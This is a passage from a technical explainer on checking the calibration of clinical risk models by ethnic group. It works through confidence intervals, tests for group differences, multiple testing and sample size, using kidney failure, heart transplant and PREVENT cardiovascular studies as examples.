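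The direction of the error for an ethnic group can also differ between cohorts. *Investigation of end-stage kidney disease risk prediction in an ethnically diverse cohort* (Goubar, Mangelis and colleagues, 2024) tested the UK version of the equation on 7,296 people with type 2 diabetes at two London hospitals, 45% of them white and 41% African-Caribbean. The equation underpredicted risk in both groups, and the largest errors were bigger for the white patients. Fitting it to these data lowered S from 0.9570 to 0.8998, which multiplies the underlying rate of kidney failure by about 2.4.

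Goubar and colleagues counted a sustained eGFR below 10 as kidney failure, whether or not the patient started dialysis. This definition probably explains little of the difference, because in the East Midlands counting even a single eGFR below 10 raised the number of events only from 429 to 483. The London patients all had diabetes and attended hospitals, and they were probably sicker in ways that the four predictors do not capture. A hospital that used the East Midlands intercept of −0.394 to correct the predictions for its own white patients would have made those predictions worse.

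## Heart transplant models in the United States: confidence intervals and tests for differences between groups

Maher and colleagues gave a confidence interval for each ethnic group's calibration intercept and slope, but they did not test whether the groups differed. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) tests for such differences in 28 models that predict whether a heart transplant recipient in the United States will die within a year.

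The researchers mainly wanted to know whether they could turn complex models into nomograms, which are charts for adding up points for each of a patient's characteristics, without losing the models' ability to rank patients. Calibration by group was a secondary question. They started from five models. One was IMPACT, a published points score, and they trained the other four on transplants from 2000 to 2016: a logistic regression, a neural network and two models that combine many decision trees. They made four nomograms from each of the five and trained three more models for comparison. IMPACT's predictors include race and sex. The models they trained use 22 characteristics of the recipient and donor, such as kidney function and the donor's age, but neither race nor sex.

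The test data covered 9,255 recipients from 2020 to 2022, of whom 859 (9.3%) died within a year. The registry recorded 5,414 recipients as White (496 deaths), 2,409 as Black (222 deaths) and 968 as Hispanic (87 deaths). The remaining 464 (54 deaths) are in an "Other" category, which combines Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial recipients.

The five original models all overpredicted, with calibration intercepts between −0.156 and −0.535, probably because one-year mortality had been higher in the training years (10.6%). Their slopes were between 0.60 and 0.81, so the predictions were also too extreme. (The paper's supplement calls a slope below 1 a sign of "prediction compression". This is the wrong way round, because predictions with such a slope are too spread out and need compressing.)

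### How precise an estimate can be

A confidence interval depends on the standard error (SE), which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample of patients to another. For the calibration intercept, it is

SE(intercept) = 1 / √(Σp(1−p))

The sum runs over everyone in the group, and p is a person's predicted risk after the intercept correction. The term p(1−p) is 0.25 for a person at 50% risk and 0.0475 for a person at 5%, so low-risk people contribute little information. When an event is uncommon, the sum is slightly smaller than the number of events. With 859 deaths, the sum is at most 859 × 0.907 = 779, which gives an SE of about 0.036. The published interval for XGBoost, one of the two tree models, runs from −0.228 to −0.084, which corresponds to an SE of 0.037.

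Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give the corresponding formula for the slope:

SE(slope) = √(I_a / (n(I_a·I_b − I_ab²)))

Here n is the number of people, I_a is the average of p(1−p), I_ab is the average of p(1−p) × LP, and I_b is the average of p(1−p) × LP². The formula is easier to understand after some algebra, which reduces it to

SE(slope) = SE(intercept) / SD(LP)

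where SD(LP) is the standard deviation of the linear predictor, with each person weighted by p(1−p). The slope describes how outcomes change as predictions change, so it is hard to estimate when everyone has much the same prediction. For XGBoost the SE of the slope was 0.054, about one and a half times the SE of the intercept, which means that the weighted standard deviation of LP was about 0.68.

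The O/E ratio has a standard error on the logarithmic scale:

SE(ln O/E) = √((1−φ) / (nφ))

φ is the base rate, so nφ is the number of events. For the whole test cohort this gives 0.0325.

These formulas are for yes-or-no outcomes. In survival data such as the kidney study's, the precision also depends on when patients leave the study, so Riley and colleagues recommend simulation instead.

### Wald, profile likelihood and bootstrap intervals

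Pigot and colleagues used Wald intervals, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, for the calibration intercept and slope. These intervals are always symmetric, which is a good approximation when a group has hundreds of events.

A profile likelihood interval is based on the likelihood, the probability that a fitted regression assigns to the observed outcomes. To get the interval for a slope, the analyst fixes the slope at each of many values, finds the best-fitting intercept a, and records the log-likelihood. The interval contains every slope whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest. It can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other.

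For a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the group's patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the measure and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pigot and colleagues used this method for the O/E ratio.

With few events, the three methods can lead to different conclusions. If a model gives each of 100 people a risk of 10% and four of them have the event, the calibration intercept is −0.98.

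| Method | 95% interval for the intercept |
|---|---|
| Wald | −1.98 to 0.02 |
| Profile likelihood | −2.16 to −0.11 |
| Bootstrap | −2.40 to −0.25 |

The Wald interval includes zero, the value for perfect average calibration, but the other two intervals exclude it. The Wald interval is the least trustworthy here because the likelihood is asymmetric. With so few events, very low true risks fit the data better than a symmetric interval allows. The bootstrap is also limited, because it can only reproduce the variety of the patients in the sample, and about 2% of the resamples would contain no events and therefore have no finite intercept.

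If none of the 100 people had the event, the Wald method would fail, and so would the bootstrap, because every resample would also have no events. Profile likelihood would still give an upper limit, of about −1.75. It is therefore the safest of the three for a small group, although its cut-off of 1.92 is a large-sample approximation.

The O/E ratio cannot fall below 0, but its confidence interval can if it is calculated on the original scale. Suppose a group of 30 people has three events, exactly as predicted, so its ratio is 1. The formula gives an SE of 0.55, and the interval 1 ± 1.96 × 0.55 runs from −0.07 to 2.07. Calculating the interval on the logarithmic scale and converting back gives 0.34 to 2.93. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) used the logarithmic scale for this reason in *External validation of clinical prediction models*.

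In large samples, the logarithmic formula and the bootstrap give nearly the same confidence interval for the O/E ratio. For XGBoost, the ratio in the whole test cohort was 0.875, with an interval of 0.821 to 0.933 from the formula and a published bootstrap interval of 0.824 to 0.929.

### Patients who share a hospital, and values that nobody measured

In their usual form, all three methods treat patients as independent of one another. Recipients at the same hospital share surgeons and procedures, so their outcomes tend to be more alike than those of recipients at different hospitals. A standard approximation is that the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of

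1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar patients within a hospital are. With 60 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.59, and the true standard error is 26% larger than the formulas suggest. Analysts can correct for this with a cluster-robust standard error, which estimates the variation from whole hospitals, or by drawing hospitals instead of patients in the bootstrap. Pigot's group did neither, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

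Differences between hospitals could affect a comparison between ethnic groups in two ways. If the groups attend the same hospitals, a hospital's good or bad results affect both groups and partly cancel out in the difference. If they mostly attend different hospitals, a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between ethnic groups. A wider confidence interval makes a false conclusion less likely but does not show whether the difference is due to hospital or ethnic group.

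Missing data can also make intervals too narrow. Pigot's group filled each gap once, with a value estimated from the patient's other data, and then treated that value as a measurement. The usual remedy is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the gaps several times with different plausible values, estimates the slope each time, and adds the variation between the results to the standard error. The effect on this study's calibration results is probably small. Serum albumin was missing for 57% of the recipients from 2017 to 2019, whose data the researchers used to choose settings, but for only 2.2% of the test group. No other predictor was missing for more than 4% of the test group.

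### Tests for a difference between groups

To test whether calibration differs between groups, the analyst fits two regressions to everyone's data, one with the same intercept or slope for all groups and one that lets it vary by group. A likelihood ratio test compares twice the difference between their log-likelihoods with a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large this statistic would typically be if the groups did not differ. With four groups, the second regression has three extra coefficients, so a statistic above 7.81 gives a p-value below 0.05.

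For the calibration intercept, Pigot's group compared

logit P(Y=1) = a + LP

with

logit P(Y=1) = a_g + LP

where a_g is a separate constant for each group. The slope stays fixed at 1 in both. For the calibration slope, they compared

logit P(Y=1) = a_g + b × LP

with

logit P(Y=1) = a_g + b_g × LP

The second regression adds group-by-LP (interaction) terms, which give each group its own slope. Both regressions have a separate intercept for each group. Without these intercepts, a group whose predicted risks were too low at every level could distort the common line and make the slopes appear to differ.

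The intercept test fixes the slope at 1, so it can give a low p-value merely because everyone's predictions are too extreme and the groups have different average risks. To check whether one recalibration would fit all groups, an analyst can instead compare the models a + b × LP and a_g + b × LP, which let the common slope b differ from 1.

A single test across four groups replaces six pairwise comparisons, but a low p-value does not show which groups differ. If only one group differs, the test has less power than a test of that group alone, because it also tests coefficients for the groups that do not differ.

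None of these tests shows whether predictions are right within any one group, because all groups could have an intercept of −0.5 and the tests would find no difference. The corresponding test within a group compares a + b × LP with LP alone, which tests jointly whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. In simulations, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023, *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*) found that this joint test was the most powerful when the error was a straight line on the log-odds scale, but that it could easily miss a curved error.

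Sadatsafavi and Petkau propose an alternative that does not assume a shape for the calibration curve. The analyst sorts people by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. If the model is well calibrated, the total varies only by chance. The method combines a test of where the total ends, which reflects the average error, with a test of how far it strays along the way, which reflects errors that cancel out overall. They suggest that Σp(1−p), where p is each person's predicted risk, should be at least 30, a cut-off they call subjective. At a base rate of 9%, a group would need about 370 people to reach it, so even the "Other" category would be large enough.

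### Three low p-values out of 112

Pigot's group tested whether the calibration intercept and slope of all 28 models differed by race or ethnic group and by sex. Three of the 112 tests had a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Measure | Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | Intercept | Race or ethnic group | 0.002 |
| IMPACT | Intercept | Sex | 0.004 |
| Neural additive model | Slope | Race or ethnic group | 0.017 |

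The neural additive model, one of the three comparison models, passes each predictor through its own small neural network and sums the results. Its calibration slope was 0.40 in Black recipients and 0.83 in White recipients. If a predicted risk of 9% were correct in both groups, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 13% for a Black recipient and 18% for a White recipient. A predicted risk of 4% would correspond to about 6.5% for a Black recipient and 4.6% for a White recipient. The model therefore exaggerates differences in risk among Black recipients far more than among White recipients.

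The p-value of 0.017 comes from the test across all four groups, not from a comparison of Black and White recipients alone. It is also one of 112 p-values. If no differences existed, an average of 5.6 of them would fall below 0.05. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.7%, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 18%. Pigot's group concluded that the three they found were about what chance would produce.

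But the tests are far from independent. The researchers derived 20 of the 28 models from the other models in the study, and all 28 make predictions for the same patients and deaths. An unusual run of deaths among Black recipients would therefore affect many models at once. The expected number of low p-values is still 5.6, but the actual number can vary much more. A count of zero or 15 would not be surprising, so the count of three is weak evidence either way.

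The common corrections work on the individual p-values instead. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.00045 here. It limits the chance of even one false alarm and is valid for correlated tests, but it is much too strict when many tests are near-duplicates. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/112, the next with 2 × 0.05/112, and so on. None of the three results is significant after either correction.

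That conclusion depends on which tests are counted together. Without the nomograms, eight models remain, with 16 intercept and slope tests by race. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0031, and IMPACT's p-value of 0.002 is below it. Adding the tests by sex lowers the threshold to 0.0016, and the p-value is again too high. A hospital considering only IMPACT would have four tests and a threshold of 0.0125, and both of IMPACT's low p-values are below that. The analyst should therefore choose the set of tests before seeing the results, and the natural set is the tests of the models that somebody might use.

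The IMPACT results also have a plausible cause. White, Black and Hispanic recipients had almost identical death rates, at 9.2%, 9.2% and 9.0%. A score that adjusts predictions for race would give these groups different average risks and therefore different intercepts, unless its other predictors happened to compensate. Both of IMPACT's low p-values concern the intercept, and it is the only original model that includes race or sex. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce low p-values in exactly those two tests. The difference in IMPACT's intercept between ethnic groups is therefore probably real, although the supplement reports only its p-value, not its size.

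### The comparison that the kidney study left out

The same question applies to the kidney failure equation, whose slope was 1.05 (0.920 to 1.18) in white patients and 0.843 (0.690 to 0.995) in South Asian patients. No patient belongs to both groups, so the two estimates are independent and the published intervals are enough to test the difference between them.

A 95% Wald interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. Dividing the widths by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.066 for white patients and 0.078 for South Asian patients. The standard error of a difference between independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squares:

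SE(difference) = √(0.066² + 0.078²) = 0.102

The difference in slopes is 1.05 − 0.843 = 0.207, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.407 and a p-value of 0.04. The intercepts have standard errors of 0.082 and 0.136, and they differ by 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.81 and a p-value of 0.002.

The difference in intercepts is therefore well established, but the evidence for a difference in slopes is fragile. The paper gives the white slope to only two decimals, and rounding alone could move the lower confidence limit from 0.007 to 0. A small allowance for patients who share a general practice, or a correction for making two tests, could do the same. The equation's predictions are probably more extreme for South Asian patients than for white patients, but the difference in slopes could be negligible or as large as 0.4.

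Yet the two slope intervals overlap from 0.920 to 0.995. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are more than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂) apart, while a test at the 5% level requires a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. In the kidney data these thresholds are 0.28 and 0.20, and the observed gap is 0.207, so the difference is significant although the intervals overlap.

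If two groups have equal standard errors, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. To make overlap match a test at the 5% level, the analyst would have to plot intervals of about 83%. When two independent 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is still significant at the 5% level.

A related mistake is to compare each group with the ideal value instead of with the other group. The confidence interval for the slope includes 1 for white patients but not for South Asian patients, which alone is little evidence about whether the groups differ. Suppose two groups both have a slope of 0.80, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.90 in the larger group and 0.50 to 1.10 in the smaller one. Only the larger group's slope differs significantly from 1, although the two estimates are identical.

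### What a test can miss in a small group

The opposite error is to treat a high p-value as proof that groups are the same. Pigot et al. report no heterogeneity in calibration across ethnic groups for any nomogram. How reassuring this is depends on how small a difference the tests could have detected.

Scaling the published XGBoost intervals by the number of deaths gives an approximate answer. The table assumes that predictions are about as spread out within each group as in the whole cohort. Its last two columns show how much a group's intercept or slope would have to differ from that of White recipients for a direct comparison to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05.

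| Group | Deaths | Margin of error, intercept | Margin of error, slope | Detectable difference, intercept | Detectable difference, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 496 | ±0.09 | ±0.14 | | |
| Black | 222 | ±0.14 | ±0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Hispanic | 87 | ±0.23 | ±0.33 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Other | 54 | ±0.29 | ±0.42 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

A difference of 0.35 in the intercept means that the odds of death, relative to the prediction, are 42% higher in one group than in the other. For Hispanic recipients, a direct comparison would miss a difference of that size one time in five, and would miss smaller differences more often. The four-group test that Pigot et al. used would generally have less power than these direct comparisons.

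The tests may have missed differences in calibration slope. All 28 models ranked Black recipients less well than White recipients, with c-statistics 0.030 to 0.069 lower. For Hispanic recipients, the c-statistics were 0.005 to 0.053 lower than for White recipients. Poorer ranking usually goes with a lower slope. If the linear predictor is normally distributed with the same spread among those who died and those who survived in both groups, the c-statistics determine the ratio of the two groups' slopes.

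For the neural additive model, the c-statistics were 0.636 in White recipients and 0.568 in Black recipients, which implies that the calibration slope in Black recipients should be 0.49 times the slope in White recipients. The observed slopes were 0.40 in Black recipients and 0.83 in White recipients, a ratio of 0.48. The explainable boosting machine, a comparison model that adds up the effects of single predictors and pairs of predictors, had c-statistics of 0.661 in White recipients and 0.619 in Black recipients, which implies a ratio of 0.73. With a slope of 0.80 in White recipients, the slope in Black recipients would be about 0.58, and a direct comparison would have only about a 40% chance of detecting that difference.

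This argument is limited because the c-statistics and the slopes come from the same deaths, so if chance produced one gap, it produced the other too. For the same reason, agreement among 28 models does not amount to 28 confirmations. The difference in c-statistics is also uncertain for a typical model. For the generalized additive model, another of the comparison models, it is 0.045, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.092 by the same method as for the kidney data. The data are compatible with equal slopes and also with slopes that differ by a quarter or more.

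Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, explain that a fairness audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features or because the subgroup was too small, and that the output is the same in each case. They built synthetic patient data with known disparities along 15 characteristics, such as insurance and housing, and compared error rates, ranking and calibration between groups. For error rates, the number of significant results for a characteristic had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the disparity, and 0.78 with the disparity divided by the smallest one that the test could reliably detect. Significance therefore partly reflected how many patients were in the smaller group, and the same arithmetic applies to real patients.

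To show that groups are similar, the analyst has to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. For their main question, Pigot's group required each nomogram to keep more than 90% of the original model's ranking ability above chance across the entire confidence interval. They set no margin when comparing nomograms with the three newly trained models, and acknowledged that such comparisons cannot establish equivalence. Comparisons of calibration across ethnic groups have the same limitation. If the acceptable difference in slope were 0.2, their data could not show that the slopes for Black and White recipients were equivalent, because even with identical estimates, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.25.

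The paper also reports one null result well. Conversion to a nomogram did not change the ranking gaps between groups, and the paper gives a typical margin of error of 0.028, small enough to detect the disappearance of a gap of 0.030 to 0.069. A similar sentence about the slopes would have shown readers how little those tests could rule out.

### How many patients each group needs

The usual advice to validate a model on at least 100 people with the event and 100 without it doesn't account for how spread out the predictions are. Snell's group simulated validation studies with different numbers of events, base rates and spreads of the linear predictor (LP), 500 times for each combination. With about 50 events, the average confidence interval for the calibration slope was wider than 0.5 in every scenario. Even with 100 or 200 events, intervals could be wide when the event was common or predictions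 varied little.

The method of Riley and colleagues is to choose an acceptable interval width and calculate the sample size from it. Rearranging the formulas for the standard errors gives

n = I_a / (SE² × (I_a·I_b − I_ab²)) for the slope

n = (1−φ) / (φ × SE²) for the O/E ratio

The analyst needs the expected base rate and the expected distribution of LP, which can come from the study that developed the model or a small pilot study. The method starts by assuming that the model is well calibrated. For the slope, the suggested SE is at most 0.0765, which makes the interval at most 0.3 wide.

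Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, with a base rate of 43%. Estimating the O/E ratio with an interval 0.22 wide required 423 people, and estimating the slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The required sample size is the larger number, 949. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 would need 2,137 people, which they judged not worthwhile because the calibration curves became only slightly more stable in simulations.

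The sample-size calculation is meant for a whole validation study, but it works for an ethnic group if the analyst uses that group's base rate and distribution of the linear predictor. In a group of heart transplant recipients with a base rate of 9.3%, a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.25 around an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 requires about 750 people, including 70 deaths. A confidence interval 0.3 wide for XGBoost's calibration slope requires about 4,600 people, including 430 deaths, based on scaling from its published interval.

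The Hispanic group is large enough for the first target but has only about a fifth of the people needed for the second. Only the White group is large enough for both. Researchers can therefore detect predictions that are too high or too low on average in a modest group, but they need many more people to find out whether predictions are too extreme.

The distribution of LP within the group can change these numbers considerably. Before their analysis, Maher's group calculated that the confidence interval for the slope would be 0.475 wide for South Asian patients and 0.237 wide for white patients. The actual widths were 0.305 and 0.26. South Asian patients had about a third as many kidney failures as white patients, but the estimate of their slope was almost as precise, probably because their predicted risks varied more. An analyst who assumed the same distribution for both groups would have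 overestimated the number of South Asian patients needed.

The smaller group largely determines the precision of a test for a difference between two groups. Even if the White group were infinitely large, the detectable difference in slope between Hispanic and White recipients would fall only from 0.52 to 0.48, so adding White patients to an already large group improves precision very little.

Waiting for more data may not work either. At the 2020 to 2022 rate, it would take about 14 years to reach 4,600 Hispanic heart transplant recipients. Between the training years and the test years, the share of recipients who were in intensive care before transplant rose from 30% to 55%, partly because the rules for allocating hearts changed in 2018. A slope estimated from 14 years of data would average over several such changes, and the model would probably be out of use before the estimate was precise.

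## Heart risk equations in Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients

The heart transplant study had too few deaths in its smaller ethnic groups to measure a calibration slope precisely. Studies of the equations that American doctors use to predict heart disease cover hundreds of thousands of patients, so sample size is less of a problem. But researchers use the same words for different measures. For example, two large studies from California report figures for Asian and White patients that seem contradictory but describe nearly the same errors.

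### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

From 2013, American guidelines recommended that doctors estimate heart risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE). These predict the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), here meaning a heart attack or stroke. Doctors used them mainly to decide who should take a statin. The developers pooled five community studies of 20,338 White and 4,288 Black adults and fitted separate equations by sex and race. There was no equation for Asian or Hispanic patients, so their doctors had to use one made for another group.

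The American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), in 2023. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues derived it from 25 datasets covering 3.3 million adults (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024).

| | PCE (2013) | PREVENT (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | ASCVD | ASCVD, heart failure, and total cardiovascular disease (either of the two) |
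| Period | 10 years | 10 and 30 years |
| Ages | 40 to 79 | 30 to 79 |
| Race | Separate equations for Black and White patients | Not used |
| Main additions | | Kidney function, statin use; optionally blood sugar, urine albumin and neighbourhood deprivation |

Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) explain the change in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*. Smoking, cholesterol levels and treatment have changed since the five community studies, so the PCE can overpredict. They also decided in advance to leave race out because it is a social construct and including it could suggest a fixed biological difference. PREVENT therefore gives two people of the same sex with the same measurements the same risk. If event rates among such people differ between ethnic groups, PREVENT will be miscalibrated for at least one group.

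Khan and colleagues reported that PREVENT had a calibration slope of 1.11 in Black adults, which they called good calibration. They were less sure about other groups because only 3% of the people in the derivation data were Asian and 5% were Hispanic, and most datasets did not divide these categories further. They expected PREVENT to underpredict risk for South Asian patients, who have more diabetes and heart disease than White patients, and asked researchers to test it in smaller ethnic groups.

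### The same numbers in opposite places

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested these equations on 361,778 primary care patients of Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. The patients had no known cardiovascular disease at the start. Over an average of 8.1 years, 22,648 had a first heart attack, stroke, episode of heart failure or related event.

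| Total cardiovascular disease | Patients | Events | c-statistic | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 81,424 | 2,606 | 0.83 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Black | 12,134 | 1,092 | 0.77 | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.23) |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 2,249 | 0.80 | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |
| White | 193,337 | 15,274 | 0.79 | 1.18 (1.11 to 1.25) |
| Other | 11,600 | 754 | 0.82 | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.23) |
| Unknown | 22,386 | 604 | 0.84 | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75) |

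The Black and White slopes are almost the same, so the race-free equation did not treat these two groups differently at Sutter.

*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. It reports what it calls mean calibration, which was 1.18 (1.14 to 1.21) for Asian adults and 0.84 (0.83 to 0.85) for White adults.

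The values 0.84 and 1.18 appear in both papers, but the groups they describe are swapped. A reader who assumed that both papers used the same measure would conclude that PREVENT errs in opposite directions in Northern and Southern California.

Au and colleagues divide predicted risk by observed risk, the inverse of the O/E ratio, so a value above 1 means overprediction. Inverted, their figures become 0.85 for Asian adults and 1.19 for White adults, close to Yan's slopes of 0.84 and 1.18. Yan and colleagues interpret a slope below 1 as overprediction, so both papers find that PREVENT predicts too much cardiovascular disease in Asian patients and too little in White patients. In both, the ratio of observed to predicted events was about 40% higher in White patients than in Asian patients.

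Other papers use another convention. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarizes a study of four health systems and reports that PREVENT underpredicted risk in three of them. It gives a "discordance" of −81% for women at one system. The minus sign means underprediction, but the size of the error depends on the denominator. There were 1.8 times as many events as predicted if the difference is a percentage of the predicted risk, and more than five times as many if it is a percentage of the observed risk.

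### A slope through ten points

Yan's slope agrees with an inverted ratio because it is not the calibration slope of the earlier sections. That slope comes from a logistic regression on individual patients, with the prediction on the log-odds scale. Yan and colleagues sorted each group's patients into ten bands by predicted risk, found the average prediction and the observed risk in each band, and fitted a straight line through the ten points:

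observed risk = α + β × predicted risk

They call β the calibration slope. If the line passes through zero, β equals the O/E ratio, because every observed risk is then the same multiple of the predicted risk. In general, β reflects errors in both level and spread. The table compares the two kinds of slope at a value of 0.84, assuming that the ten-point line passes through zero and that the model with the logistic slope is right at a predicted risk of 5%.

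| Predicted risk | True risk if the ten-point slope is 0.84 | True risk if the logistic slope is 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

The two slopes agree fairly well at a predicted risk of 20%. At 1% they imply opposite errors, because the ten-point slope means that every prediction is too high, while the logistic slope means that predictions are too extreme, so the low ones are too low. A logistic regression on the middle column would give a calibration slope of about 0.99 and a calibration intercept of about −0.2, so lowering every prediction would correct it. Correcting the last column would require shrinking the predictions towards the average.

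*PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, by Gauen, Petito and colleagues, covered 161,202 Kaiser members aged 30 to 39 and reported a ten-point slope from linear regression and a predicted-to-observed ratio. For Black members the slope was 1.84, close to the reciprocal of the ratio (1/0.54 = 1.85). The regression intercepts were all between −0.001 and 0.001, as expected for a line through zero. They could be mistaken for calibration intercepts on the log-odds scale, where 0 means that the average prediction is right. Nearly twice as many Black members had events as predicted, so their calibration intercept would be about 0.62.

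The names add to the confusion, because Gauen and colleagues call their ratio "calibration-in-the-large", the older name for the calibration intercept. Before comparing two papers, a reader needs to find out whether each regression used risks or log odds, whether it used individual patients or band averages, and which quantity is the numerator of the ratio. The quickest way to check the numerator is to find a group for which the paper prints both the average predicted risk and the average observed risk.

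That check also shows that the ten-point slope can miss overprediction. For Hispanic patients, the slope of 1.02 suggests slight underprediction, but Yan and colleagues give a predicted risk of 5.8% and an observed risk of 5.5%, which is slight overprediction. The problem is clearer for Asian Indian patients, whose slope of 0.99 was the best of any Asian group, even though Yan's predicted-to-observed ratio was at least 1.23 in every Asian group. This can happen because a line can run parallel to the diagonal and still lie below it. Stevens and Poppe made the same objection to reporting a logistic slope alone.

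The highest band also affects the slope more than the others do. Most people have a low risk of heart disease and a few have a high one, so the tenth point lies far to the right of the rest. Suppose the ten average predictions are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 20%, and all are exactly right except the last, where the true risk is 16%. The fitted slope is then 0.81. A reader would think that the model overpredicts by a fifth, even though nine patients in ten have accurate predictions and the O/E ratio is 0.93.

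The confidence intervals are also hard to trust. The slope interval was 0.14 wide for White patients, who had 15,274 events, and 0.17 wide for Vietnamese patients, who had 69. With about 220 times as many events, the White interval should be roughly 15 times narrower. The widths are probably so similar because the intervals reflect how closely the ten points follow a line, which can happen by luck in a small group. With 69 events, the O/E ratio alone is uncertain by more than 20% in either direction, so the published slope interval for Vietnamese patients (0.78 to 0.95) is probably much too narrow.

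### What counts as an event, and for how long

The two studies agree more closely than their methods justify. PREVENT predicts events over ten years, but Yan's patients were followed for an average of 8.1 years. Yan and colleagues' observed risks are simply the share of patients who had an event, which for Hispanic patients was 2,249 of 40,897, or 5.5%. Patients who left after four years without an event are therefore counted as if they had stayed healthy for ten. At the observed event rate, about 7% of Hispanic patients would have had an event within ten years, and the prediction of 5.8% would be too low.

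The ten-point slopes are also too low if they were calculated from the same shares. A rough correction for follow-up raises the Asian slope from 0.84 to about 1.0 and the White slope from 1.18 to about 1.3. Au and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Kaplan–Meier method.

The studies also defined events differently, which has the opposite effect. Yan's group counted a diagnosis code from any outpatient, emergency or hospital visit as an event, while Au's group counted only hospital diagnoses and deaths. A broader definition includes more events, and White patients of about the same average age had 9.4 events per 1,000 person-years at Sutter and 8.2 at Kaiser. So the close match in levels, 0.84 with 0.85 and 1.18 with 1.19, is probably partly due to two differences that happened to cancel. The gap between Asian and White patients is more reliable, because a broader definition or a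 shorter follow-up affects both in much the same way. After the rough correction, White patients at Sutter still had about 30% more events than Asian patients relative to their predictions.

PREVENT accounts for deaths from other causes, but the Kaplan–Meier method used to estimate the observed risk at Kaiser does not. As in the kidney study, this makes the observed risk somewhat too high, especially in older groups. It may explain part of the underprediction for White adults, who were three years older on average than the Asian adults. Smoking status was missing for about 30% of the members, and Au's group assumed they were all non-smokers. This lowers the predictions for the smokers among them, though the overall effect is probably small.

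Treatment can make a model appear to overpredict. Doctors use PREVENT to estimate risk without treatment, but some patients avoid an event because they start statins during follow-up. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) notes that the equations' development did not fully account for this. If Asian patients started statins more often than White patients, part of the gap between the two groups would reflect treatment rather than faulty prediction.

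### Inside the category "Asian"

Both studies divided Asian patients by family origin. The last column shows the inverse of Au's ratios, so a value below 1 means overprediction there, as it does in the second column.

| Total cardiovascular disease | Yan: ten-point slope | Au: predicted / observed | Au, inverted (O/E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) | 1.29 (1.19 to 1.40) | 0.78 |
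| Filipino | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.82) | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 0.94 |
| Korean | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.93) | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.56) | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) | 1.23 (1.12 to 1.37) | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.95) | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.38) | 0.81 |
| Asian Indian (Yan), South Asian (Au) | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) | 1.08 (0.97 to 1.18) | 0.93 |

Au and colleagues also report a ratio of 1.04 (0.91 to 1.19) for other Southeast Asian adults, such as Cambodian and Thai members.

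The single figure for Asian patients describes few of these groups well. If Kaiser divided every Asian member's prediction by 1.18 to correct the average, predictions for Korean members would still be 18% too high, and predictions for Filipino members, which were nearly right, would become 10% too low. The figure also depends on which Asian groups live near the health system. Asian Indian and Chinese patients made up 61% of Sutter's Asian patients, while Filipino members were the largest group at Kaiser, at 32%. Another 24% of Kaiser's Asian members had not specified an ethnicity.

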